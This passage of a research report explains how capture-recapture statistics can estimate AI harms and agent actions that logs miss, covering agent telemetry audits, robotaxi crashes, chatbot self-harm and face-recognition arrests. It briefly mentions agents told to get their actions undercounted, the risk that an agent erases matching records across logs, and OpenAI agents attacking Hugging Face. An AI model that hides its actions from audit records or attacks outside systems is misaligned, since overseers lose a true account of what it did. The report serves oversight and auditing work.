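- The agent's telemetry, which its software sends out as it makes calls.
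- The access log, which lists the calls that arrived at the receiving end.
- The end state, meaning the condition in which the agents left the systems they worked on. It shows an action only if nothing later overwrote or undid it.

Programs called relays forwarded the records for the telemetry and the access log. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same time and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, the agent's telemetry missed 19% of the actions, the access log 30% and the end state about 40%. About 7% of the actions, or 23 per run, appeared in none of the three.

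### The two-list formula again

The agent's telemetry and the access log tended to lose the same actions because their relays failed together. Theodoro therefore merged them into one list, "any telemetry", and compared it with the end state using the Lincoln-Petersen formula. Adding up the 277 runs in the main analysis gives these counts:

| | In the end state | Not in the end state |
|---|---|---|
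| In at least one telemetry log | 46,294 | 30,323 |
| In neither telemetry log | 9,223 | 6,252 |

The last number comes from the hidden ledger. The formula estimates it as 30,323 × 9,223 / 46,294, or about 6,041, which is 3% too low. The estimate is close because the end state contained about 60% of the actions that telemetry recorded and about 60% of those it lost, so θ was close to 1. Individual runs varied more. In the middle half of the runs, the θ that would have given the exact total was between 0.83 and 1.29.

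### Allowing for losses in blocks

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that each action's record is lost or kept independently, but telemetry usually disappears in blocks. *Resiliency*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source telemetry toolkit OpenTelemetry, explains that the toolkit's collector keeps unsent records in a queue in memory. If the collector crashes, it loses everything in that queue. If the destination stays unreachable, the collector retries for five minutes by default and then drops the oldest records.

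Fifty actions lost in one outage provide less information about the general pattern of loss than fifty lost on separate occasions. An interval that ignores this is too narrow. Theodoro's estimator therefore splits each run's counts by session and by the route the actions took, and checks whether these groups differ more than chance would explain. It then calculates a factor φ, which is 1 if they do not and larger if they do. The interval widens by roughly the square root of φ, so a φ of 4 about doubles its width.

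The widened interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, with a median width of 32 actions. An ordinary interval from Chapman's version of the formula, applied to the same two lists, contained it in 250 runs, with a median width of 24. The two point estimates were about equally accurate, typically within 4 actions of the true number.

### How good the result is

The estimator's interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, a coverage of 97%. Theodoro had named the estimator in advance, after a pilot, and had required the lower end of a 95% interval for coverage to be at least 90%. It was 94.4%, so the estimator passed.

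But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 because they failed checks, mostly on timing. If all 23 count as failures, 269 of 300 runs succeeded, with an interval from 85.7% to 92.6%, which does not show that the 90% standard was met.

That calculation is probably too harsh. The laptop's power log shows that most of the excluded runs happened around the time the laptop went to sleep or while its battery was low, and runs in which no relay was shut down also failed the same checks. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left a full record, and the estimator's interval contained the true number in 19 of them. Counting those 19 would bring the total to 288 of 300 runs. However, Theodoro worked this out after seeing the main results, and a run with bad timing isn't a proper test of the method.

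The overlap between runs is a more serious problem. Each run drew its 24 sessions from a pool of 72, so two runs from the same pool shared 8 sessions on average. The 277 runs therefore provide less evidence than 277 independent ones would. Theodoro estimates that the overlap reduces the effective number of runs by a factor of 2.9, which would still leave the lower end at 91.5%. But the factor could be as high as 7.5, and if it is above about 4, the result falls below the standard.

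The end state was essential. When Theodoro compared only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. On average, 56 actions per run were missing from both logs and the estimate was 54 too low, so it included almost none of the missing actions. These averages imply a θ of roughly 35 between the two logs. Two AI incident databases that rely on the same newspapers could fail in the same way.

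Theodoro also compared the capture-recapture estimator with a simpler method that looks for gaps in the numbers attached to each request. The capture-recapture estimate was closer to the truth in 223 of the 277 runs. Much of that advantage probably came from the end state, which the simpler method did not use.

In a separate condition, each relay failed at its own time and one of the two calling programs stopped permanently. The interval contained the true number in 49 of 51 runs. An estimate adds little to a plain count of distinct actions when the records are nearly complete. Here, only about 3% of the actions were missing from every record, and the estimate was closer to the true number than the count was in only 25 runs, with 15 ties.

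### Failures with no warning

Four earlier studies by Theodoro started with complete logs and deleted entries by simulation. They identified four situations in which the method falls short:

| Problem | 95% intervals that contained the true number |
|---|---|
| Matching entries by their effects instead of an exact identifier | 89.3% |
| Actions that no log listed individually | 75.9% |
| Losses in blocks, with an interval that ignored them | 55.9% |
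| Losses that depended on the action | 18.7% |

Inexact matching narrowly missed the 90% standard. The second problem arose when agents could use a batch tool, which carries out many actions in one call. Theodoro had expected the agent to run between 5% and 30% of its actions through this tool, but it ran 86%. Reading the individual actions out of the batch scripts did not help, because all the lines of a script then disappeared from a log together. Coverage in those tests was between 34% and 61%. Theodoro added the analyses of losses in blocks and losses that depended on the action after seeing results, so their figures are better evidence that the method can fail than of how often it would.

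Nothing in the output gave any sign of these failures. A short calculation shows why. If L is the number of actions missing from both telemetry logs, p is the share of those that the end state contains, and q is the share of all other actions that it contains, then

error in the total = L × (p − q) / q

The auditor can calculate q from the records, but calculating p requires knowing L, which includes the actions the auditor is trying to count.

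The two shares could easily have differed in the live study. The end state contained only 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81% from the last fifth. The sessions started at different times, so an outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end, and the differences mostly averaged out. If an outage had instead removed 56 actions, all from the first fifth of their sessions, about 31 of them would be in no record, but the formula would estimate 13. The interval around that estimate would be just as narrow as when the estimate is right.

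Nobody deliberately deleted or altered records in the live study. In some runs of the earlier studies, the agent was told in one general sentence to get its actions undercounted, with no method suggested. This is a weak test of concealment, because an agent or a company that knew which records an auditor would compare could try to remove the same actions from all of them.

### Six conditions for relying on the estimate

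Theodoro concludes that an auditor can rely on this kind of estimate under six conditions:

1. No trustworthy counter numbers every action. If there is one, the auditor should read it and has no need for an estimate.
2. The auditor can match entries exactly, for example by an identifier that the model cannot change.
3. Whatever route an action takes, at least two logs list it individually, and a log does not lose a whole batch as one.
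4. One of the records is of a different kind from the others, so that it does not miss actions for the same reasons.
5. The actions that the other logs lose together are as likely as any others to appear in that different record.
6. The interval allows for losses in blocks.

An auditor has to check these conditions by studying how the system works, because a violation would not show up in the estimate. The live study did not test them one at a time. It had no batch tool, so it assumed the third condition. The fifth held on average across the runs but was not tested within any single run.

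### What carries over to harm

The conditions are also worth checking for lists of harm. Suppose an outsider merges the press databases and compares them with coroners' files on deaths linked to chatbots. The fifth condition then requires that a death the press missed be as likely to appear in those files, with the chatbot mentioned, as a death the press covered. That is doubtful if coroners ask about chatbots mainly after reading about them. The third condition rules out harms that can reach only one list, such as a hiring decision recorded only in the employer's log. Just as log records can be lost in blocks, cases can be added to a list in blocks when an editor searches one country's press.

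The accuracy is much less likely to carry over. Eighty-three percent of the actions appeared in at least one telemetry log, so even a large error in estimating the rest would have had a limited effect on the total. If the end state had been only half as likely to show an unlogged action as a logged one, the estimated total for an average run would have been about 8% too low.

Now suppose there were 1,000 deaths and the press covered 50. Coroners' files include 40% of those 50 but only 20% of the other 950, so they are again half as likely to include a death the press missed as one it covered. The lists share 20 deaths, with 30 only in the press and 190 only in the coroners' files, for a total of 240. The estimate is 240 + 30 × 190 / 20, or 525, just over half the true number.

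The experiment was also small and artificial. It used one test rig and replayed old sessions, so an agent could not react when something went wrong. It counted actions, most of which would harm nobody. Even with a total for unlogged refunds, somebody would still have to investigate a sample of them to estimate how many customers lost money.

Above all, the auditor in this experiment can read every record. European law will give some authorities part of that access. Zhao notes that high-risk AI systems must be capable of automatic logging from 2 December 2027 for some uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Under the EU AI Act, a competent authority that gives reasons can request these logs, but only those the provider controls, and the end state may be on a customer's computers. Journalists and researchers get no such right.

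Outsiders can also get access if a company agrees. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let the independent evaluator METR examine transcripts of what the agents had done. METR (2026) checked how complete the transcripts were against a second record, a message board where the agents had written to each other. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

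The first 285 or so transcripts held a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and found the likely agent for six more.

Using the same reasoning as capture-recapture, METR concluded that the final set of transcripts held a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. The check covers only what agents did on the board, and OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board.

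## What can be estimated for robotaxi crashes, chatbot-related self-harm and wrongful arrests

Robotaxi crashes, self-harm linked to chatbots and wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches all leave some record outside the company. To estimate how many cases those records miss, an outsider needs two lists that cover the same kind of case, come from different sources and contain enough detail to match cases between them. Robotaxi crashes come closest to meeting these requirements, although the two official crash lists can't be used together for this estimate.

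### Two crash lists from one company

The natural unit to count is a crash that happened while the car was driving itself, but the threshold for reporting one has varied. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes that caused any amount of damage. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its own reporting order in 2021, which at first covered every crash involving a self-driving car. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the narrower rules that took effect in June 2025. A company now has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. It must report less serious crashes the following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, its car was the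 only vehicle involved, or its car hit something.

California adopted the federal crash-reporting rules on 28 April 2026. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, applies them to both testing and commercial service. Each company therefore reports the same crashes to the state and federal agencies, and comparing the two lists cannot reveal a crash that the company left out of both.

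Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Transdev, the contractor responsible for its test drivers, both used to report crashes with a test driver on board to the federal list. A crash that only one of them reported would have shown that the other had missed it. Business partners are hardly independent, but comparing their reports might at least have exposed carelessness. NHTSA now accepts one report per crash because it found that duplicates added little to its investigations and sometimes caused confusion.

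### How well the news tracks reported crashes

News coverage is a separate source, but it includes few robotaxi crashes. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions companies reported to the California DMV from January 2019 to February 2025. (They call this 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV had 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

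They also assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of each series. The two series agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. An algorithm for detecting abrupt changes found five in the DMV series and three in the news series, and only two coincided. Someone who followed only the news would have missed a change in April 2020, which probably reflects the pandemic's effect on testing.

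The news is therefore a poor guide to trends in reported crashes, but this comparison can't provide a total. Abraham and colleagues did not match individual crashes, so their results don't show how many are on both lists. The lists also cover somewhat different events, since the 75 incidents from the database include a few outside California and some with Teslas that a human was supervising.

California's reports are also incomplete, although Abraham and colleagues treat them as the closest available approximation to the truth. According to The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, Waymo's reports to the DMV omit a six-car pileup on 19 January 2025 that killed a man and his dog, even though the crash had been in the news. The state's reporting rule at the time applied to companies testing self-driving cars, so it may not have covered a car in commercial service.

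### What the federal reports can support

Federal crash reports can show a trend only while the reporting rules stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues took 537 incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from the federal data, and estimated that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By their figures, incidents fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. The researchers had high confidence in the incident counts, but the reporting rules changed in mid-2025. Companies no longer had to report many minor crashes or file duplicate reports, so some of the fall probably comes from the new rules rather than from safer driving.

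The old rules captured many events that most people would not call crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of those because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or nothing resembling a crash had happened, as when the arm of a parking gate struck the car. Of the 736 remaining crashes, they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 (22%) to the police.

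The total therefore depends heavily on the definition. The table compares Teoh and colleagues' count for driverless Waymo cars with two others. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) used Waymo's federal reports from four cities, almost all filed under the new rules. The third count comes from an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, as summarised in Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*.

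| What counts as a case | Cases | Driverless miles | Cases per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash in Waymo's federal reports, June 2025 to April 2026 | 648 | 116 million | 5.6 |
| A crash that a reasonable person would report to the police, 2021 to 2024 | 64 | 50 million | 1.3 |
| A liability claim for damage or injury | 11 | 25.3 million | 0.4 |

The first rate may be too high, because the 648 crashes could include some with a test driver on board, while the mileage covers only driverless trips. All three rates rely on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. California's new rules require mileage data, with monthly reports due from August 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen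 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

An incomplete list of crashes can still settle some questions. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reported crashes per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 such crashes instead of 64. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have had to leave out 139 crashes or describe them as trivial. That is hard to believe, particularly for serious crashes, which reporters would probably have noticed.

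The comparison still depends on the company's honesty, because Teoh and colleagues judged severity from company-written descriptions. They cite a 2024 consent order between NHTSA and another robotaxi company, Cruise, which had not fully reported a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

### Crash lists that no company supplies

Police files would make a better second list, but they are also incomplete. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Alsop and Langley, cited in *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), matched hospital and police records in New Zealand and found that the police had recorded fewer than two thirds of hospitalized vehicle occupants. The share varied with the severity of the injury. Serious crashes are probably more likely to appear in both the police files and the company's reports, which would make an estimate from the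 two lists too low.

Matching would be awkward because NHTSA removes details from the reports before publishing them. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one about a police car that reversed into a stationary Waymo in San Francisco. The reproduced report gives the month, the time (6:08 am) and the car's model, but not the day or the street names.

Waymo reported about 23 crashes a month in San Francisco between June 2025 and April 2026. If they were spread evenly around the clock and the time in a police file could be off by up to 15 minutes, there would be a nearly 40% chance that a second Waymo crash that month also fitted the file. Details such as the reversing police car would identify the right crash in many of these cases, but some published narratives are blank.

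California's earlier reports would have been easier to match to police files, because *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.48* required the company to name everyone involved in the collision where it could. A regulator with the full reports and the police files could match them without publishing any names.

Researchers have so far compared company and police records without matching individual crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for example, compares the types of crash in the federal reports with those in a national sample of police-reported crashes. No published study appears to match companies' reports to individual police or insurance records, or to use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of robotaxi crashes.

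A city's own records could provide a small second list. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* links to a weekly log of incidents reported by city departments and residents through the city's 311 service. Staff do not verify the reports, and the log leaves out incidents that people mention only on social media.

Waymo's federal reports include 74 crashes in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. Suppose the city's log for the same months had 20 confirmed crashes that met the federal definition, and 15 of them were among the 74. The estimate would be 74 × 20 / 15, or about 99 crashes, with a 95% interval of 86 to 142. If θ, the odds ratio between the two lists, were 3 because both were more likely to include serious crashes, the estimate would be 138.

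Nobody has published such a comparison, but it could be done if the city checks its log and NHTSA or Waymo supplies the missing days and streets. Until then, outsiders have a fairly good count of the crashes that companies reported and can add cases that surface elsewhere. The count of fatal crashes is probably complete. Teoh and colleagues assumed that none had gone unreported because a fatal crash would have attracted so much press attention, which is reasonable while robotaxis are still a novelty.

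### Self-harm: cases, users and conversations

The published figures on chatbots and self-harm differ enormously, mostly because they use different units:

| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD's monitor | Individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week | – | 0.15%, or over a million |
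| Mengesha and colleagues | US conversations in which somebody seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Those conversations in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage self-harm | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Dividing one row by another does not give the chance that a bad conversation leads to an injury, because the databases contain cases that became news and nobody knows what share of all injuries those are. The two databases also differ slightly. The six cases in the AI Incident Database include suicidal thoughts as well as physical harm, while the OECD's three cases involve harm to four people.

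Individual cases are the only unit here that capture-recapture could use, and there are too few of them. For 2025, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate has a very wide interval whether the two databases share one, two or three cases:

| Cases on both lists | Distinct cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 9 to 98 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 to 41 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 to 39 |

Even 98 is not a safe upper limit, because both databases rely on the press.

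Lawsuits would add names and dates that make matching easy, but a family that sues a chatbot company is likely to be in the news already. Many cases may also end before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite a January 2026 CNN report that Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers.

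A support group for bereaved families might know of deaths that never reached a court. But if the group also referred its members to lawyers or journalists, its list would overlap with theirs because of those referrals. Coroners' files would be a better source because coroners investigate suicides whether or not the family complains, but the files would be useful only where coroners routinely asked about chatbots.

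All of these lists probably over-represent the same kinds of victims. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the high-profile suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a role involve teenagers. Parents may search a child's phone and then challenge the company, while the phone of an adult who lived alone may go unchecked. If so, an estimate that pools all ages would be too low, and there are fewer than ten cases, too few to estimate each age group separately.

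### How OpenAI's percentages become 4 million conversations

The estimate of 4 million bad conversations in 2025 does not come from counting conversations. Mengesha and colleagues built it up in five steps:

1. They took the number of people who used ChatGPT each week, which was 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between.
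2. They kept the 18% or so who were in the United States.
3. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
4. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week.
5. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

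Outsiders did the arithmetic, but they could not check the 0.15% or the shares of bad responses, which both rest on OpenAI's own figures.

The estimated total for 2025 was two thirds higher than for 2024, but by December 2025 the weekly number had returned to roughly its January 2024 level. For January 2024, the method gives 34 million × 0.15% × 60%, or about 31,000 bad conversations a week. For December 2025, it gives 243 million × 0.15% × 8%, or about 29,000. Most of the harm in 2025 came before August, when use was growing fast and responses had not yet improved. If OpenAI's October figure of 8% was too low, the December estimate is also too low, and the weekly number fell by less than these figures suggest.

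Some of the assumptions probably make the estimate too high. OpenAI measured bad responses in what it called "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide, and chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones. A conversation that lasts several weeks may also count more than once.

Other assumptions push the estimate down. The 0.15% covers people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while Mengesha and colleagues' question includes anyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts. One user may also have several such conversations in a week.

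The total is proportional to the 0.15%, so if the true share were 0.3%, the estimate for 2025 would be 8 million instead of 4 million. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures significantly. The method also applies the 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to every month back to January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues did not calculate an interval, but as a rough judgement they allow for an error of about a factor of two in either direction, which would put the 2025 total between 2 million and 8 million.

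Without the companies' help, researchers can use surveys to estimate how often people turn to chatbots for support. An October 2025 survey found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. Researchers could also ask about suicidal thoughts, though a survey would be a less reliable way to find out how the chatbot responded.

For now, outsiders can document between six and nine cases of self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2025, depending on how many cases appear in both databases. The 4 million figure gives a rough idea of how often chatbots responded badly, if OpenAI's numbers are sound. Neither figure is enough to estimate how many people died or were injured.

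### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

With face recognition, the deployer is usually a police force, which keeps any log of its searches. Mengesha and colleagues chose to count people whom US state or local police wrongly arrested because face recognition misidentified them. An arrest has a name, a date and a place, so matching arrests across two lists should be easy. It is much harder to find out whether a face-recognition search led to the arrest.

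The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, has compiled the best-known list of wrongful arrests. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it has ten cases in eight states up to the end of 2024, including two for each year from 2022 to 2024. They also found six matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2022 and six for 2024, but give no count for 2025, although they had set out to compare it with 2024. A language model estimated that the six entries for 2024 involved between 15 and 71 people harmed, so at least some of those entries must describe several arrests and can't be matched to a single person.

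The entries for 2022 appear to describe one person each. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 6 if both of the ACLU's cases for that year are among the six, and 12 if only one is. Neither is a credible national total. Both lists include only arrests that led to a lawsuit or press coverage, so θ is almost certainly above 1.

Court records could reveal arrests that no journalist heard about, since a dropped charge usually leaves a file. But the file may not mention face recognition, for example if the police treated the result as a tip and then relied on a witness who picked out the same person. Searching for the term would mostly find cases in which a defence lawyer had already raised it, which are also the cases most likely to reach the ACLU. A person who never learns about the face recognition search is very unlikely to be on any of these lists.

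### What police search logs could add

Search logs could supply both the exposure and the missing cases, but few are public. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that seven federal law enforcement agencies had made about 60,000 face-recognition searches by April 2023, based on records that began between early 2018 and mid-2019. State and local police make most US searches, and nobody has systematically counted theirs.

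Mengesha and colleagues therefore used the share of places whose police have the technology as a substitute for exposure. In 2020, police in 54 of 268 sampled cities (20%) had it. Extending the trend gave 27% for 2024 (range 20% to 41%) and 32% for 2025 (range 25% to 56%). This measure counts a force that makes one search a year the same as one that makes thousands. Mengesha and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the number of wrongful arrests and declined to say whether the problem was getting better or worse.

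A state could get a better estimate of wrongful arrests by opening its police forces' search logs to researchers. The researchers would follow each search to any arrest that resulted, then find out whether the police had arrested the wrong person. A dropped charge would not be enough to show this, because prosecutors drop charges for many reasons.

The researchers could then use the ACLU's list to check whether the logs were complete. Suppose they confirmed 40 wrongful arrests from the logs, and the ACLU already knew of 10 in the state. If 7 of those 10 were among the 40, the logs would contain an estimated 70% of all cases, and the total would be 40 / 0.7, or about 57. With only ten known cases, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, which gives a total between 43 and 115.

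The estimate would probably still be too low. A lawyer can prove much more easily that face recognition led to an arrest if the search was logged, so the ACLU is more likely to hear about those cases. An arrest might be missing from both lists if the officer informally asked a colleague in another force to run the photo. Without access to the logs, outsiders can report as a minimum the ACLU's ten cases up to the end of 2024, plus any others in the AI Incident Database.

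## Random samples and audits as an independent second list

For robotaxi crashes, chatbot cases and wrongful arrests, the existing lists depend on each other because the same publicity or paperwork puts cases on more than one list. Researchers can avoid this by compiling the second list themselves from a random sample of the people who could have been harmed. If they pick one user in 500 at random, they will reach about one in 500 of the cases in the company's log and about the same share of the cases missing from it. The random draw makes θ equal 1, so nobody has to argue about whether two organisations worked separately. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls this kind of design "the only sure-fire way" to ensure independence in practice.

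Random sampling also handles unequal capture. Even if the company's log heavily favours conspicuous cases, this doesn't bias the estimate, because an obscure case is just as likely as a conspicuous one to be in the sample. The company must close its log before the researchers draw the sample, or it could search the chosen users' accounts more carefully than the rest.

### How census offices check their counts

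The United States has checked its census with a survey since 1950. The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (2021) explains that staff list the homes in about 10,000 blocks from scratch, ask residents where they lived on census day, and match the answers to the census. The bureau then uses the Lincoln-Petersen formula, adjusting for duplicates and for groups that are harder to count. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the bureau keeps the survey separate from the census. For example, survey staff do not use the census's address list, because a basement flat missing from that list would then be missing from both counts.

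The survey indicated that the 2020 census had missed 5.8% of people. Duplicates, other mistaken entries and records the bureau had filled in statistically offset nearly all of these omissions, so the census total was within 0.24% of the survey's estimate.

People in randomly chosen blocks may still not answer the survey. Parents who leave a small child off the census form may also leave the child out of the interview. An estimate based on births, deaths and migration put the undercount of children under five higher than the survey did, which suggests that the census and the survey missed some of the same children. The survey's standard errors were also 60% to 80% larger than in 2010, because the sample was smaller and fewer households responded during the pandemic.

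Matching records between the two lists is a large part of the work. The Office for National Statistics ran a similar voluntary survey for the 2021 census of England and Wales. Software alone matched 93.1% of individual records, and further work, including checks by a team of 50 people, raised this to 97.3%. Stopping at 93.1% would have raised a simple two-list estimate by about 4.5%. This error would have been larger than the undercount the survey was meant to measure, because the census count was 97% of the office's final estimate.

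### Combining a random sample with a biased list

A census office doesn't know the size of the population, but a company knows roughly how many users it has. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, show how to use such knowledge. Their example is a retirement community that tests volunteers for a disease. People with symptoms are more likely to volunteer, so the results can't show how common the disease is. Once voluntary testing has closed for the day, staff test a small random sample of all residents, which Lyles and colleagues call the anchor stream. The estimated number of cases is

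N = (cases on the existing list) + (cases found only in the sample) / s

where s is the share of the population in the sample. Ge and colleagues adapted this formula for lists that contain false entries. Chance affects only the second part, which has a standard error of

√(cases found only in the sample × (1 − s)) / s

Lyles and colleagues tested the method on simulated communities of 500 people, 50 of them infected. Estimates from a 10% random sample alone had a standard deviation of 20 cases. Adding the voluntary tests, which caught about 55% of the infected, reduced the standard deviation to 14. Without the voluntary tests, the random sample would have to be about twice as large to do as well.

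Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, adapt the method to lists that record only positive results, as a company's log of harms would. They applied it to the cancer registry in Georgia that Ge and colleagues had studied. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences among 1,029 patients. The random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had already reported. The three methods gave almost the same total but very different intervals:

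| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Two-list formula (Chapman's version) | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Anchor stream | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

False entries reduce the benefit. In simulations by Ge and colleagues with 100 true cases, the ordinary two-list formula gave an average estimate of 303 when only a third of the flagged cases were true. A version corrected for false entries gave about 100, but was hardly more precise than the random sample alone.

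### A survey of chatbot users

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and researchers ask a random 20,000 of them whether they have needed medical treatment after stopping a prescribed medicine on the chatbot's advice. Forty say yes. The company's log contains 5,000 such cases, including 10 of the 40, so the log captures about 25% of cases and the total is about 20,000.

| Method | Calculation | Total | 95% interval |
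|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 40 / 0.002 | 20,000 | 13,800 to 26,200 |
| Lincoln-Petersen | 5,000 × 40 / 10 | 20,000 | 12,400 to 35,000 |
| Anchor stream | 5,000 + 30 / 0.002 | 20,000 | 14,600 to 25,400 |

The researchers can estimate the total from the survey alone because they drew the sample themselves and know what share of all cases it reached. The Lincoln-Petersen formula instead estimates that share from only the 10 cases found in both the survey and the log, so its interval is the widest.

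The log narrows the survey's interval by only 13%, but would halve it if the log were 75% complete. The log's main advantage here is that it records the chatbot's exact words about the medicine, the date and the model version, while a respondent may remember only roughly what the chatbot said.

Comparing the survey with the log also shows what share of cases the log captures, which can be used to estimate totals in later years. If the company logged 6,000 cases the next year and that was still a quarter of all cases, the total would be about 24,000. But with only 40 cases in the survey, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 40%. It would also change whenever the company changed how it looks for harm.

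The comparison is harder to carry out than the survey alone. Respondents must agree to let somebody look up their accounts, and some will refuse. Researchers usually need the company's help to match respondents to the log, so they have to trust its answers or find a way to check them.

A random sample lets researchers check the company's count of matches. If the company said that 20 of the 40 were in its log, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would fall to 10,000. But a random 0.2% of users should include about 10 of the log's 5,000 cases, and chance would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 surveys. The researchers would have good reason to suspect that some matches were false or that somebody had added cases to the log after seeing the names. Depositing a copy of the log with a regulator before the survey would rule out late additions.

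The company could also distort the sample, because it usually holds the only list of users. It might leave out closed accounts, and people who were harmed are probably more likely to have closed theirs. Researchers could survey the general public instead, but if one adult in ten used the chatbot, they would have to survey about 200,000 adults to reach 20,000 users.

### What a survey misses

Lyles and colleagues require that almost nobody in the random sample refuses. That is realistic in a retirement community but not in a survey about chatbots. Suppose half of the unharmed users reply, but only a quarter of the harmed ones do. The researchers then get about 10,000 replies, 10 of them from harmed users. The survey alone gives an estimate of 10,000 harmed users in total, and the anchor stream formula gives about 12,500.

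The Lincoln-Petersen formula is less affected by this problem. If harmed people are equally likely to reply whether or not they are in the log, about a quarter of the 10 will still be in it, which gives an estimate close to the correct total of 20,000. With only two or three shared cases, the estimate would be very imprecise. In a larger survey, though, the lower bias would be a good reason to use the log and accept a wider interval.

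Measuring rare harms takes very large samples. If 200 of the 10 million users had suffered a harm, a survey of 20,000 would find none of them about two thirds of the time. Finding 40 would take about 2 million respondents. A survey of 20,000 that finds no cases is still useful, because it suggests that fewer than about 1,500 users were harmed.

False reports also matter more when a harm is rare. If one in 1,000 unharmed respondents wrongly reported the harm, perhaps because they misremembered which website had given the advice, the survey would find 60 cases instead of 40, and the estimated total would rise to 30,000. Researchers can reduce this error by asking for medical records or saved conversations, but not everyone will have them.

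Researchers can't survey people who have died. They could ask surviving members of the household, as interviewers did in Gaza, but relatives may not know that the person had confided in a chatbot. Rejected job applicants can be surveyed, but many don't know whether software made the decision. To count harms like these, researchers need to sample the company's records.

### Reading a random sample of the logs

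Auditors who read raw logs can estimate how many conversations contain a defined kind of bad response, including those the company's own filters missed, without relying on users' memories or willingness to reply. They can't find out what happened after a conversation ended, so they can count instances of dangerous advice but not injuries.

Bad responses may be too rare for a simple random sample to catch many, so auditors should sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose a log has 100 million conversations, and the company's filter has flagged 50,000. Auditors read 500 of the flagged ones and find that 300 are bad, which implies about 30,000 among all those flagged. They also read 20,000 unflagged conversations and find four bad ones, which implies about 20,000 more. The total is about 50,000, but the unflagged estimate is very uncertain, because four cases in the sample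 are compatible with anything from about 5,000 to 51,000 in the log.

The company could still influence the result by supplying a sample that isn't random, or by deleting conversations or failing to log them. If it gave the auditors a numbered index of every conversation, they could choose the sample themselves. They could also check for missing conversations by comparing the length of the index with an outside measure of use, such as the company's computing bills.

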